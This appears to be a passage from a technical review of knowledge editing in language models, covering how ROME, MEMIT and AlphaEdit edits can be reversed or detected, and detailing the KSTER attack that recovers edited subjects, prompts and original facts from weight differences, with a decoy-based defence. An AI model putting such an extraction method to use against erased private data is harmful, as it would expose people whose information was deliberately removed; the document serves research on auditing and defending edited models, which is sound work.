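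Matching only the first token is a lenient test of reversal. Before editing, GPT-J continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and after reversal with "the north of the country". Both begin with "the", so the reversal counts as a success. To examine how much the first token determines, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made edited models start with the original model's first token. Between 37% and 57% of the following tokens then matched the original model's, depending on the model and editor.

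Two other measurements suggest the repair is real. Youssef and colleagues used KL divergence to compare the edited model's full next-token probabilities, before and after the repair, with those of the original model. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. The repair reduced it from 11.57 to 0.22 on GPT-J and from 8.99 to 1.53 on Qwen2.5. The researchers also tested Llama 3 on six language tasks at k = 15, and the reversed models did as well as the edited ones.

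### Detecting edited weights by unstable predictions

The same truncation can show that someone has edited a matrix. If an edit is among the largest parts, dropping them one by one should change the model's output more than it would in an unedited model, even on unrelated text. Youssef and colleagues had the model generate five tokens after each of 100 Wikipedia passages, for every k from 0 to 15, and counted the different continuations for each passage.

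With ROME edits, GPT-J produced 2.46 different continuations on average, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 with edits and 1.36 without. The test doesn't require a list of facts that might have been edited, and it may help to identify the edited layer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes an earlier detector that does require specific facts to check, which it classifies using the model's hidden states or output probabilities.

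Neither average indicates how many edits a model has received. The experiment compared models with one edit to models with none, and a thousand edits would not necessarily make the output a thousand times less stable. The test might also miss AlphaEdit edits, which do not seem to be among the first 15 parts.

### Reversing a thousand edits

In their appendices, Youssef and colleagues applied the reversal tool to MEMIT and AlphaEdit in three settings: a single edit, 1,000 facts written in one batch, and 1,000 facts written in ten successive batches of 100. They excluded failed edits and truncated all the edited matrices together. The table gives the best reversal rate, followed by the k that produced it. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

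| | Single edit | 1,000 in one batch | 1,000 in batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81% (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) | 81% (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) | 62% (1,165) |

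They left Mistral out of the sequential test because it performed poorly. They also reversed single MEND edits, and got 74% on GPT-2 XL and 71% on GPT-J by dropping only one part from each matrix. Dropping more made the results worse.

Going from one edit to 1,000 lowered the rate by about eight points for MEMIT on Mistral and Qwen2.5, but barely changed it for AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues conclude that the approach is robust across these settings, which seems fair if the aim is to undo everything. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) is more pessimistic, saying that changes to the weights are difficult to revert without the original model. That claim fits the Qwen2.5 results better than the GPT-2 XL results.

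The values of k are less reassuring, because reversing one AlphaEdit edit in Llama 3 meant dropping more than half of an output matrix's singular parts (at most 4,096) in every edited layer. Dropping that many may weaken the edited layers so much that the answer comes mostly from the rest of the model, and it no longer cuts out just a prominent edit. The check on the six language tasks covered only single ROME edits at k = 15, so it gives little evidence about the damage at these larger values.

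The best rates also depend more on the model than on the number of edits. GPT-2 XL reached 81% in all four of its settings, and Llama 3 stayed between 62% and 64%. Perhaps the truncation itself limits these rates by changing some answers whether or not the model has been edited. Applying the same k to an unedited model would test this.

A defender would also have to choose k without knowing the original answers. The choice hardly matters for ROME, because the rates level off. It matters more for MEMIT on GPT-J, where Youssef and colleagues got their best result for 1,000 edits at around k = 100. Jiang and colleagues dropped 512 parts from each edited matrix of a GPT-J model with 100 MEMIT edits. Agreement with the original model rose only from 35% to 40% on the facts they wanted to reverse. They used reworded prompts, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that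 512 was too many.

The best k also can't be used to count edits. For 1,000 facts written by MEMIT in one batch, it ranged from 105 on GPT-J to 1,065 on Qwen2.5. On Llama 3, one AlphaEdit edit required removing about twice as many parts as 1,000 edits did.

### Why MEMIT's edits are harder to remove

On Qwen2.5, the best rate for a single edit was 63% with ROME and 55% with MEMIT. MEMIT's rate is probably lower because it divides each edit among several layers, so the change to any one matrix is smaller relative to the original weights, like the small edit in the example above. For AlphaEdit, Youssef and colleagues believe that the projection makes edits less pronounced. They did not measure the size of the edits for either method.

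Jiang and colleagues' results support the explanation for MEMIT. They wrote 100 CounterFact facts into each model and used bottom-rank approximations as a rough stand-in for the original, dropping 256 parts from GPT-2 XL and 512 from larger models. After sequential ROME edits to one layer, the truncated model agreed with the original on 95% of the facts to be reversed for GPT-2 XL and 79% for Llama 3. Agreement was 97% and 72% with SimIE, which adjusts sequential ROME edits so that the result resembles a single-layer batch, and 83% and 61% with MEMIT. Spreading the edits over layers therefore seems to matter more than batching them. However, MEMIT differs from ROME in other ways, and they did not test it on a single layer.

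A thousand small edits can still add up to a large change in the matrix. If many of them share an object, what their residuals have in common may be among the largest parts of the edited matrix, and removing those parts would weaken many edits at once. This would help explain why removing about a hundred parts from GPT-J reversed 59% of a thousand edits, though nobody in these experiments checked what those parts contained.

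### All the edits disappear together

Bottom-rank approximation offers no way to select which edits to remove. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation by dividing their 100 facts into 50 to reverse and 50 to keep. They compared the truncated model with the original model on the facts to reverse, and with the edited model on the facts to keep.

| 100 CounterFact edits | Facts to reverse: agreement with original model | Facts to keep: agreement with edited model |
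|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 95% | 21% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 79% | 31% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 83% | 48% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 61% | 24% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 83% | 34% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 51% | 35% |

Before any reversal, the edited GPT-2 XL already agreed with the original on 21% of the facts in the other half. The 21% in the first row is therefore about what we would expect if every edit had disappeared, so it does not mean that a fifth of them survived. Jiang and colleagues then developed a method for removing only chosen facts, which requires the subject and relation of each one.

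Holmov and colleagues removed edits in bulk by training a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that switches off some entries of an edited matrix and leaves the others unchanged. Training favoured masks that made the original object more probable than the new one, switched off few entries, and kept the model's behaviour close to the original model's. Training therefore required the original model and a set of known edits. The trained mask can be applied to edits that were not used in training.

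For MEMIT, they trained the mask on a GPT-2 XL model with one batch of 1,000 facts and tested it on a different 1,000. The mask switched off 4.5% of the entries in one edited layer. The model's top prediction then matched the original model's for 78% of the test facts, compared with 14% for edited models without the mask. With the mask, the match rate was 65% on Llama 3.2 and 60% on Qwen2.5. The mask also made ordinary text prediction somewhat worse. On Llama 3.2, perplexity (lower is better) was 9.46 before editing, 10.78 after editing and 12.53 with the mask.

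One fixed intervention can undo most of a batch of edits without information about the facts in it. Holmov and colleagues argue that different edits rely on the same weights to draw excessive attention in later layers, which suppresses the original facts without erasing them. As further evidence, they report that keeping a mask active while ROME made new edits reduced its success rate from 98% to 38%. They did not test AlphaEdit.

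## Naming the edited subjects from a weight difference

The tools in the previous section undo edits without identifying them. KSTER, an attack that Sun and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, can identify them, but it also needs the original weights. It compares the model's weights from before and after a batch of edits, then returns a list of the edited subjects and, for each one, a ranked list of prompts that the editor may have used.

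They suggest that the method could expose private data that a developer meant to erase, but could also help auditors check that an update contains only the corrections its developer claims.

### Why the difference alone does not identify the edits

Take the toy layer from the first section again, with two inputs, two outputs and C equal to the identity matrix. One list of edits asks for the output to change by (2, 1) at the key (1, 0), and by (1, 2) at the key (0, 1). A second list asks for a change of (3, 3) at the key (1, 1), and of (1, −1) at the key (1, −1). An editor that meets its targets exactly writes the same matrix for both lists:

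```
 2   1
 1   2
```

If (1, 0) is the Space Needle's key, the Space Needle is on the first list but not the second. The matrix fits both lists equally well, along with infinitely many others, because any two independent keys in the plane can form such a list as long as the requested changes match what the matrix does to those keys.

The same holds for any number of edits N. As in the first section, ΔW = AB, where the rows of B are the input directions, and this product also equals (AM)(M⁻¹B) for any invertible N×N matrix M. M has N² entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix, so for 100 edits the weight difference leaves 10,000 numbers undetermined.

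### The space that all the lists share

Mixing changes the individual input directions but not the space they span, because each row of M⁻¹B is a linear combination of the rows of B, and multiplying by M recovers the rows of B. So ΔW may still determine the key space, the set of all linear combinations of the keys, even though it does not determine the separate keys.

For MEMIT, a short calculation confirms this. The method's update is ΔW = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹, which has the keys on both sides of the inverse. To untangle them, start from this product:

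KᵀC⁻¹(C + K Kᵀ) = Kᵀ + KᵀC⁻¹K Kᵀ = (I + KᵀC⁻¹K) Kᵀ

Multiply by the inverse of (I + KᵀC⁻¹K) on the left and by the inverse of (C + K Kᵀ) on the right:

(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹ = Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The right-hand side is MEMIT's formula without the R. Putting R in front of both sides gives the second form of the update:

ΔW = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

Sun and colleagues reach the same result with the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a sum of matrices. Multiplying by C on the right now cancels the C⁻¹ at the end:

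ΔW C = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ Kᵀ

ΔW C is the product of a left-hand factor and Kᵀ, whose rows are the edited keys, so every row of ΔW C is a weighted sum of those keys. If the residuals are linearly independent, the left-hand factor has rank N, and the rows of ΔW C span the same space as the edited keys.

Knowing that the editor was MEMIT does not remove the ambiguity. If we replace the keys K with the mixtures KM, for any invertible matrix M, and the residuals R with R(I + G)⁻¹(Mᵀ)⁻¹(I + MᵀGM), where G is the key overlap matrix KᵀC⁻¹K, MEMIT's formula gives exactly the same ΔW. So infinitely many false lists of keys and residuals would produce the same weight difference as the true list.

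The false lists fail instead because their keys do not belong to any subject. A column of KM might be half the Space Needle's key plus half of Gazi University's, and probably no name produces that vector. An attacker can therefore start from names and check which of their keys lie in the recovered space. Finding all N keys also removes the remaining ambiguity, because it fixes M, and ΔW k then gives the change that the edits together made at each key k.

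### Testing a pool of names

The first stage of KSTER needs ΔW, the matrix C, the original model and a candidate pool of names.

1. Compute the rank of ΔW and take it as the number of edits, N.
2. Multiply ΔW by C and apply an SVD. The first N input directions, collected as the columns of a matrix V, span the key space.
3. Put each name from the pool into one fixed sentence, run the sentence through the original model, and record the name's key k.
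4. Score the name by ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖, the share of the key's length that lies inside the key space.
5. Return the N names with the highest scores.

A key scores 1 if it lies entirely in the recovered space and 0 if it is perpendicular to that space. Suppose a layer has three inputs and the recovered space is the plane of the first two. A name with the key (0, 1, 0) scores 1. A name with the key (3, 0, 4) scores 0.6, because the key has length 5 and its projection onto the plane has length 3. For a single ROME edit, the space is a line and the score is the cosine between two keys.

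The scores of edited and unedited names are much further apart in real layers. A random vector with GPT-J's 16,384 key dimensions would score about 0.08 against the key space of 100 edits. Unedited names probably score higher than that because the keys of real names have some directions in common, but the gap is still wide.

The attacker does not know which sentence the editor used, so the fixed sentence normally differs from it. In the main experiments the fixed sentence was "The mother tongue of ... is", even when the subject was a company or a building. This works because a subject's key changes little from one sentence to another, though the small change means that even a true subject usually scores slightly below 1. When Sun and colleagues tried four other sentences, including "The US dollar ... earns each year is", the share of subjects found never fell below 93%.

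MEMIT edits several layers, so the attacker can choose among several weight differences. KSTER uses the one from the shallowest edited layer, which is layer 3 in GPT-J. This is the only edited layer where the original model produces exactly the keys that MEMIT used, because changing a layer's weights shifts the keys at the layers above it. Using this layer also reduces the computation needed to test a large pool of names, since each name passes through only the first few layers.

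For AlphaEdit, Sun and colleagues project each candidate's key with P before scoring it, because ΔW contains nothing that P removes. The attacker needs P here but does not have to multiply by C.

### How many subjects the test finds

The experiments used GPT-J and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each run, Sun and colleagues drew 10, 50 or 100 facts at random from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE and wrote them into the model in one batch. The pool contained the subjects of all 2,000 records. They measured recall, the share of edited subjects among the N names returned, and averaged it over five runs.

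A baseline for comparison uses only the models' outputs. It puts each name into the same sentence, compares the next-token probabilities before and after editing, and returns the N names for which these changed the most. The table gives the results for 100 edits, where picking names at random would find about 5% of the edited subjects.

| Subject recall, 100 edits | MEMIT, from weights | MEMIT, from outputs | AlphaEdit, from weights | AlphaEdit, from outputs |
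|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 95% | 88% | 96% | 86% |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 99% | 68% | 99% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 94% | 59% | 95% | 51% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 99% | 92% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 99% | 69% | 99% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 98% | 58% | 99% | 55% |

AlphaEdit deletes information from the keys, which has no visible effect on the weight-based test. The deletion seems to make the edits harder to detect from outside the model on Llama 3, where the baseline finds fewer than half of them.

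The attack returns exactly as many names as there are edits, so each subject it misses is replaced by a wrong name. At a recall of 94%, about six of the hundred names on the list belong to subjects that were never edited. An attacker may not mind that, but an auditor would have to check a name in some other way before accusing a developer of making that edit.

The number of edits hardly affects the weight-based test, which found between 93% and 100% of the subjects at every batch size. The baseline gets worse with more edits. On Llama 3 with AlphaEdit and CounterFact, it fell from 76% with 10 edits to 52% with 50 and 45% with 100. Sun and colleagues say that the changes in the outputs become entangled in larger batches. This is consistent with the algebra, since an edit also shifts the outputs for unedited names with similar keys, and a larger batch has more of these names. They also say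 that the baseline does about as well as the attack at 10 edits, which is true of GPT-J but not of AlphaEdit on the other two models.

For single ROME edits, the attack found the subject every time. The baseline missed only once, on Qwen2.5 with zsRE. Each combination had just five trials, which is too few to detect rare failures reliably.

The pool of 2,000 names was small and came entirely from the dataset that supplied the edits, so Sun and colleagues enlarged it to up to 10 million with names from IMDb, the film database. For 100 MEMIT edits, recall fell by at most three percentage points. On Llama 3 with CounterFact, it fell from 99% to 96%, so only about four wrong names out of nearly 10 million made the list. IMDb's entries are people, while many CounterFact subjects are places, companies or products, which may be easy to tell apart from film actors. For edits about private individuals,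 however, a long list of people is the right kind of test.

### Ten batches in a row

A developer might make several batches of edits before releasing new weights. This causes little trouble for the attack at the shallowest edited layer, because the keys there stay the same from batch to batch. The rows of ΔW C for each batch are combinations of keys from that batch or earlier ones, so the rows for the total difference between the first and last model lie in the span of all the keys.

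Sun and colleagues tested the attack on up to ten successive batches of 100 facts, using only the accumulated weight difference. After ten batches, it found between 95% and 99% of the 1,000 subjects on CounterFact, depending on the model and editor, and nearly all of them on zsRE. These rates match or slightly exceed those for one batch.

If the pool still contained only the subjects of 2,000 records, the comparison makes the results for the later batches look better than they are. Half of the names would then be correct answers, so random guessing would find about 50% of the edits instead of 5%. A test with 1,000 edits and the IMDb names would be more informative. The attack also doesn't show which batch a name was in, because the space of all the keys is the same whatever order the editor wrote them in. Someone who had downloaded each intermediate release could subtract each one from the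 next and treat every batch separately.

### From a subject to a prompt

Knowing an edit's subject does not tell us which relation was edited. KSTER's second stage looks for the relation by testing prompts, using the models' outputs instead of their weights.

The method relies on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is zero when one token gets all of it. After an edit, the new object usually becomes much more probable than anything else, so the entropy for the edited prompt should fall. For "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the probability would concentrate on "Paris", while the probabilities for "The Space Needle was designed by" should change less.

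For each subject, the attacker inserts the name into every prompt in a second pool and measures the entropy in both the original and edited models. The attacker then ranks the prompts by relative fall, which is the decrease in entropy divided by the entropy before editing. This guards against prompts whose continuation is nearly certain with or without an edit. Sun and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that picks the prompt with the lowest entropy in the edited model. On CounterFact, the relative fall ranked the correct prompt first in 47% to 51% of cases, and the simpler method did so in 31% to 37%. The two methods were within three percentage points of each other at ranking the correct prompt in the top 20, so using the original model mainly helps to rank the correct prompt first.

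Once an attacker knows the subject and prompt, the rest of the fact is easy to recover. The edited model completes the prompt with the new object, and the original model completes it with the old one. If the developer was erasing private data, the attacker wants the old object.

The table gives results for 100 MEMIT edits and a pool of 1,000 prompts. The first two columns count only exact matches with the editor's prompt. The last two cover the whole attack, from the weight difference to the original object.

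| 100 MEMIT edits | Correct prompt ranked first | Correct prompt in top 20 | Original object, top 1 | Original object, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 50% | 99% | 35% | 78% |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 51% | 94% | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 47% | 97% | 33% | 81% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 32% | 83% | 28% | 62% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 33% | 76% | 7% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 8% | 55% | 25% | 65% |

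The results for AlphaEdit were similar or somewhat lower. Its worst case was again Qwen2.5 on zsRE, where the correct prompt ranked first for 7% of the edits and in the top 20 for 42%.

The attack identifies nearly all the subjects, but its best guess at the original object is right at most about a third of the time. The original object is much more often among its top twenty guesses. That list is more useful if the attacker can check each guess, which may be quicker for a named person's employer than for their medical condition.

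Sun and colleagues attribute the lower prompt recall on zsRE to the more complex wording of its questions. For Qwen2.5, the original object was recovered there more often than the exact prompt, probably because the original model can give the same answer when a question is worded differently. It is less clear why the reverse was true for Llama 3, where the right prompt was recovered for a third of the edits but the original object for only 7%.

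They also enlarged the pool to 10,000 prompts by adding 9,000 that another language model had written. They report that top-20 recall fell by no more than 2%, which is right for CounterFact, but on zsRE the recall for Qwen2.5 fell from 63% to 52%. Prompts seem harder to tell apart than names, probably because many prompts are rewordings of one another.

EditScope, the tracing tool of Youssef and colleagues, may offer a way to shorten the search. It infers the new object from the edited weights without any prompt. An attacker who knew that the new object was "Paris" could discard every prompt that the edited model completes with a different object. However, EditScope's tests covered only one edit at a time, so this would not yet work for a batch of 100.

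### Two ways the prompt ranking fails

When the correct prompt is not near the top, it tends to rank either between 6 and 100 or between about 700 and 1,000, at the bottom of the pool.

The edit about the band Anaal Nathrakh belongs to the first group. The editor's prompt, "Anaal Nathrakh, that was created in", came 17th. The top five were mostly other prompts about places, such as "The headquarters of Anaal Nathrakh is in" and "Anaal Nathrakh was developed in". Sun and colleagues call this semantic ambiguity. In their view, the edited model treats the subject as something that has a location, such as a company, rather than as a band.

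The form of the update suggests a simpler cause. Because the key hardly depends on the relation, the edit adds nearly the same residual whichever relation a prompt about Anaal Nathrakh uses. The model is then likely to complete any prompt that could end in a place name with the new place, and to do so more confidently than before. If this is right, the weak dependence on the relation makes the first stage easier, because the attacker can find a subject without knowing the editor's sentence, but the second harder, because many sentences show the effect of the edit. It would also mean that these failures are partial, since someone who sees five prompts about location at the top has still learned that the edit concerned a place.

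In the second group, which Sun and colleagues call confused edits, the entropy rises instead of falling. They explain that the requested change conflicts with the statistics in C, so the editor only partly succeeds. The new object becomes more probable but does not dominate.

For example, suppose the original model gives "Seattle" a probability of 95% and "Paris" 5%, which is an entropy of 0.29 bits. An edit that only partly succeeds might leave both at 50%. The entropy is then 1 bit, more than three times as high, and the correct prompt drops to the bottom of the ranking.

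The method depends on the original model having been unsure, and this weakness could matter more in practice. With the same numbers, if the edit succeeds completely and the model now gives "Paris" 95% and "Seattle" 5%, the entropy is 0.29 bits again, so it has not fallen. The original model was often unsure in the tests of Holmov and colleagues on GPT-2 XL. But a developer who erases someone's phone number does so because the model has memorised it, and the model may well be confident about it. The second stage could therefore do worse on real private data than on CounterFact. The first stage would not be affected, since it does not use the outputs.

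### What the guarantee assumes

Sun and colleagues prove that the first stage returns exactly the edited subjects if certain assumptions hold. The measured recall was usually a few percentage points below 100%, so at least one assumption must fail to some extent in practice.

The most likely is the assumption of separation, which requires every edited name in the pool to lie closer to the key space than every unedited name under the fixed sentence. This is almost the same as assuming that the test works. The proof is still useful because it shows that there is no other obstacle and that the algebra recovers the right space. Experiments have to establish whether real names are well separated, and the tests with 10 million names are the best evidence that most are.

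In the experiments, the true subjects are always in the candidate pool, because the edits and the pool came from the same 2,000 records. An attacker can't be sure of this. KSTER always returns N names, so if a subject is missing from the pool, a wrong name takes its place. The wrong name would probably have a low score, which an attacker could notice, but the missing subject would stay unknown. Sun and colleagues list the need for candidate pools as a limitation and expect that later attacks may not need them. Recall hardly drops with 10 million names, so pool size does not seem to be the main difficulty. The attack is weakest against subjects that are not on any list, such as an internal project name.

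**The method assumes that the keys and the residuals are each linearly independent.** In a space with thousands of dimensions, one key is very unlikely to be an exact combination of a hundred others. Two edits with the same subject come close to violating the assumption, but they would produce only one name anyway. Residuals can also be nearly parallel when many edits share an object. If two edits have identical residuals, ΔW C contains only the sum of their keys, and the two edits add only one to the rank. Each subject then scores about 0.71 instead of 1 if the keys are perpendicular and equally long. Some of the CounterFact batches must have contained repeated objects, yet recall stayed high, so identical residuals seem to be rare enough not to matter in batches of 100.

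**The attacker knows the editor.** They must know whether to multiply by C or project with P. They don't need the constant λ that scales C, because changing it scales every row of ΔW C equally and leaves the recovered space unchanged. A rough estimate of C can also be enough. Developers typically estimate C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, but for MEMIT the attack reached its full performance with about 100 samples, even when they came from other text collections. An error in C tilts the recovered space slightly, and Sun and colleagues prove that the result stays exact as long as the tilt is less than half the angle that separates edited from unedited names.

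The edited subjects are harder to identify if the developer also fine-tuned the model, because the difference between the two releases would then include the effects of both editing and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change every direction of a matrix, so the rank would no longer give N, and the key space would be mixed with other directions. The experiments did not cover this case, although ordinary model updates often involve further training. An editor can also obscure the trace on purpose, but this somewhat reduces the model's general abilities.

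### Beyond the rank cap

The largest of these experiments had 1,000 edits, well below GPT-J's rank cap of 4,096. We can only infer how the test would perform with 10,000. The rank would no longer show the number of edits, so the attacker would not know how many names to accept, and even true subjects would score below 1.

With 10,000 edits, an edited key would score roughly 0.64, the square root of 4,096/10,000, if the 4,096 recovered dimensions were a random selection from the space spanned by the edited keys. A random vector in GPT-J's 16,384 key dimensions would score about 0.5. With 100 edits, an edited key would score 1 and a random vector about 0.08.

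In this idealised case, edited names would still score higher than unedited ones, so ranking a pool of names might still find many of them. But real keys, unlike random vectors, cluster in the directions that ordinary text uses most. With 10,000 edits, the recovered space would probably include many of those directions. Unedited names would then score higher than 0.5, and some would outrank edited names.

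## Edits that share a subject or have similar keys

A list of edited subjects doesn't show what the editor changed about them. Sun and colleagues' KSTER attack searches the models' outputs for these changes. But anyone who knows the subjects can also compute their keys, and these keys and the weight difference are enough to calculate every residual in a single MEMIT batch. The calculation is reliable when the keys are far apart but fails when two are nearly the same, as is usual for two facts about one subject.

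### Recovering the residuals from known keys

The second form of MEMIT's update is ΔW = R (I + G)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹, where G is the key overlap matrix KᵀC⁻¹K. Multiplying by K on the right turns the last factors into G:

ΔW K = R (I + G)⁻¹ G

If the keys are linearly independent, G has an inverse. Multiplying both sides by G⁻¹(I + G), which equals I + G⁻¹, leaves the residuals alone on one side:

R = ΔW K (I + G⁻¹)

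Each column of ΔW K is the change the whole batch makes at one subject's key. The factor in brackets rescales these changes and removes the crosstalk, which is the part of one edit's change that appears at another edit's key. For a first batch of AlphaEdit edits, KᵀPK replaces G. If an editor meets its targets exactly, ΔW K already equals R.

The rank cap does not apply to this calculation. If the keys are independent, G has an inverse, so someone who already had the keys of 10,000 edits to GPT-J could compute all 10,000 residuals in exact arithmetic.

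After recovering an edit's residual, one still has to work out which fact it encodes. MEMIT's layer-3 residual in GPT-J is one sixth of the gap to the target vector z, so multiplying it by six and adding it to the subject's original hidden state after layer 8 would restore z. One could then insert z into the original model and prompt it about the Space Needle with no other edit present. KSTER instead compares the outputs of the complete original and edited models, so the other edits in the batch can interfere.

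Sun and colleagues also designed a defence called subspace camouflage, which mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update. On Llama 3, a moderate setting worsened the average rank of the true subjects in the candidate pool from 51 to 394, while 96% of MEMIT's edits still succeeded. The defence hides the edited subjects but leaves ΔW K unchanged by design, so someone who already had the exact keys could still apply the formula.

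Errors are the main difficulty. The released weights may contain rounding errors, C may be a rough estimate, and the keys may come from a different sentence than the one the editor used. The formula multiplies any error in ΔW K by I + G⁻¹. If G scales some combination of the edits by an eigenvalue g, then I + G⁻¹ scales that combination by 1 + 1/g, so small eigenvalues cause large errors. Similar keys produce small eigenvalues because the difference between them is a short vector.

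### Two edits with overlapping keys

Suppose two edits have keys of length one, C is the identity matrix, and c is the cosine between the keys. Then G has ones on its diagonal and c in the other two entries, so its eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. The table shows what MEMIT delivers at each key and the largest factor by which the recovery formula can multiply an error.

| Cosine between keys | Share of own residual | Share of the other residual | Largest error amplification |
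|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 101 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | no recovery |

At a cosine of 0.9, the formula for the first residual is

r₁ = 6.26 × ΔW k₁ − 4.74 × ΔW k₂

The formula finds r₁ by subtracting one of the vectors on the right from the other. Both vectors are large and they are similar, so a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them.

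The damage affects the difference between the two residuals more than their sum. The formula multiplies by only 1.5 to recover the sum r₁ + r₂, but by 11 to recover the difference r₁ − r₂. If one edit moves the Space Needle to Paris and another moves a similar tower to Rome, it is still easy to read what the two residuals have in common but hard to read what distinguishes Paris from Rome.

The editor handles the same component poorly. Each key receives 65% of its intended residual when the two residuals are equal, which is more than with perpendicular keys, but only 9% when they are opposite. *EAMET* (2025) makes a related argument that, in large batches, the edited model reproduces individual facts less accurately when the similarities between their residuals do not match the similarities between their keys.

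The factor of 11 depends on the scale of C. If the diagonal entries of G were 9 instead of 1, the amplification at a cosine of 0.9 would be only 2.1. A lower λ makes these entries larger, so an editor that writes facts more strongly also leaves residuals that are easier to recover.

### How similar real keys are

When two prompts begin with the same subject, as in "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is", the two facts have identical keys in every layer. Only words before the name can make the keys differ.

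*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured the distances between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the prompt began with the subject, the distance between keys for different facts about John Smith was 0. When the relation came first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is", the average distance was 10.5. Keys for different people were about 26 apart with either wording. If all keys had the same length and keys for different people were perpendicular, a distance of 10.5 would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.84.

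Other models give similar values. Sun and colleagues found the same stability across prompt templates on Llama 3. They suggest this is because more than half of the model's attention went to the subject's own tokens in each template. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared statements, questions and instructions about the same fact. The cosine between keys was 0.88 to 0.92 on Qwen2.5-7B and above 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B. For different subjects, it averaged 0.04 on Qwen and 0.11 on Llama.

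The keys of most pairs of subjects are thus nearly perpendicular, and for these subjects the recovery formula should work even with a slightly inexact key. In the simple setting of the table, using a key with a cosine of 0.9 to the true one would shrink the recovered residual by a tenth without changing its direction.

Similar names are an exception. Liu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the keys of the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16. After the model was edited to state that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also connected the iPhone 11 with Musk. This happened with both editors they tried on this example.

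### Overlap as the editor measures it

These cosines are only a rough guide, because the entries of G also contain C⁻¹. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, included it. For each pair of keys they computed

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

This is an off-diagonal entry of G divided by a diagonal one. It is also the share of the residual that a single ROME edit to subject i would add at subject j's key. Its value can change if i and j are swapped, because their keys may differ in length.

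They took 128 CounterFact facts that all 11 of their models complete correctly and computed p for every pair in every layer. Nearly all the values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some clear overlaps. To compare models, they used kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the centre and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. It was higher in early layers than in late ones, and lower in Llama 2 than in the other two families, even though the Llama 2 models were larger.

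Hu and colleagues interpret high kurtosis as weak overlap. That is reasonable for typical pairs, but kurtosis would also be high in a model where a few pairs have identical keys and all others are perpendicular. Those few pairs cause the most trouble when separating edits. The table lists some of the strongest overlaps in the first layer.

| Value of p, first layer | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
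|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 20th-highest value | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

In GPT-J, 14 of the 16,256 values were 1.00, and the next highest was 0.13. Hu and colleagues say that the overlapping pairs are closely related in content and that larger models draw finer distinctions. They expect that giving Mayakovsky a new native language in this layer would also change Bukovsky's.

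A simpler explanation is that the names end alike. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky share their last letters, and both software versions end in ".1". Further down GPT-J's list, Windows 2000 overlaps slightly with the Honda S2000. GPT-J runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the last token of a name. Two names with the same last token would then have exactly the same key, which would also explain the drop from 1.00 to 0.13.

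If so, these pairs are a poor guide to the layers that MEMIT edits. By layer 3, attention has combined the tokens of each name, so Mayakovsky and Bukovsky should be easier to tell apart. Exact collisions between different subjects are probably rare in these layers, although the kurtosis results suggest that mild overlaps become more common with depth.

### Several facts about one subject

One overlap on the list comes instead from a shared subject. The University of Washington appears in two of the 128 facts, once as "based in" Seattle and once as "located in" Seattle, and p was 1.00 in all four models. The two facts have identical keys because they have the same subject, so a deeper layer would not help.

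When the keys are identical, G has no inverse. In the setting of the two-edit example, N facts about one subject would each receive (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / (N + 1), which is close to the average residual. MEMIT adds the residuals together when it writes the edits, so the weights contain only the sum, and no calculation on them can separate the facts.

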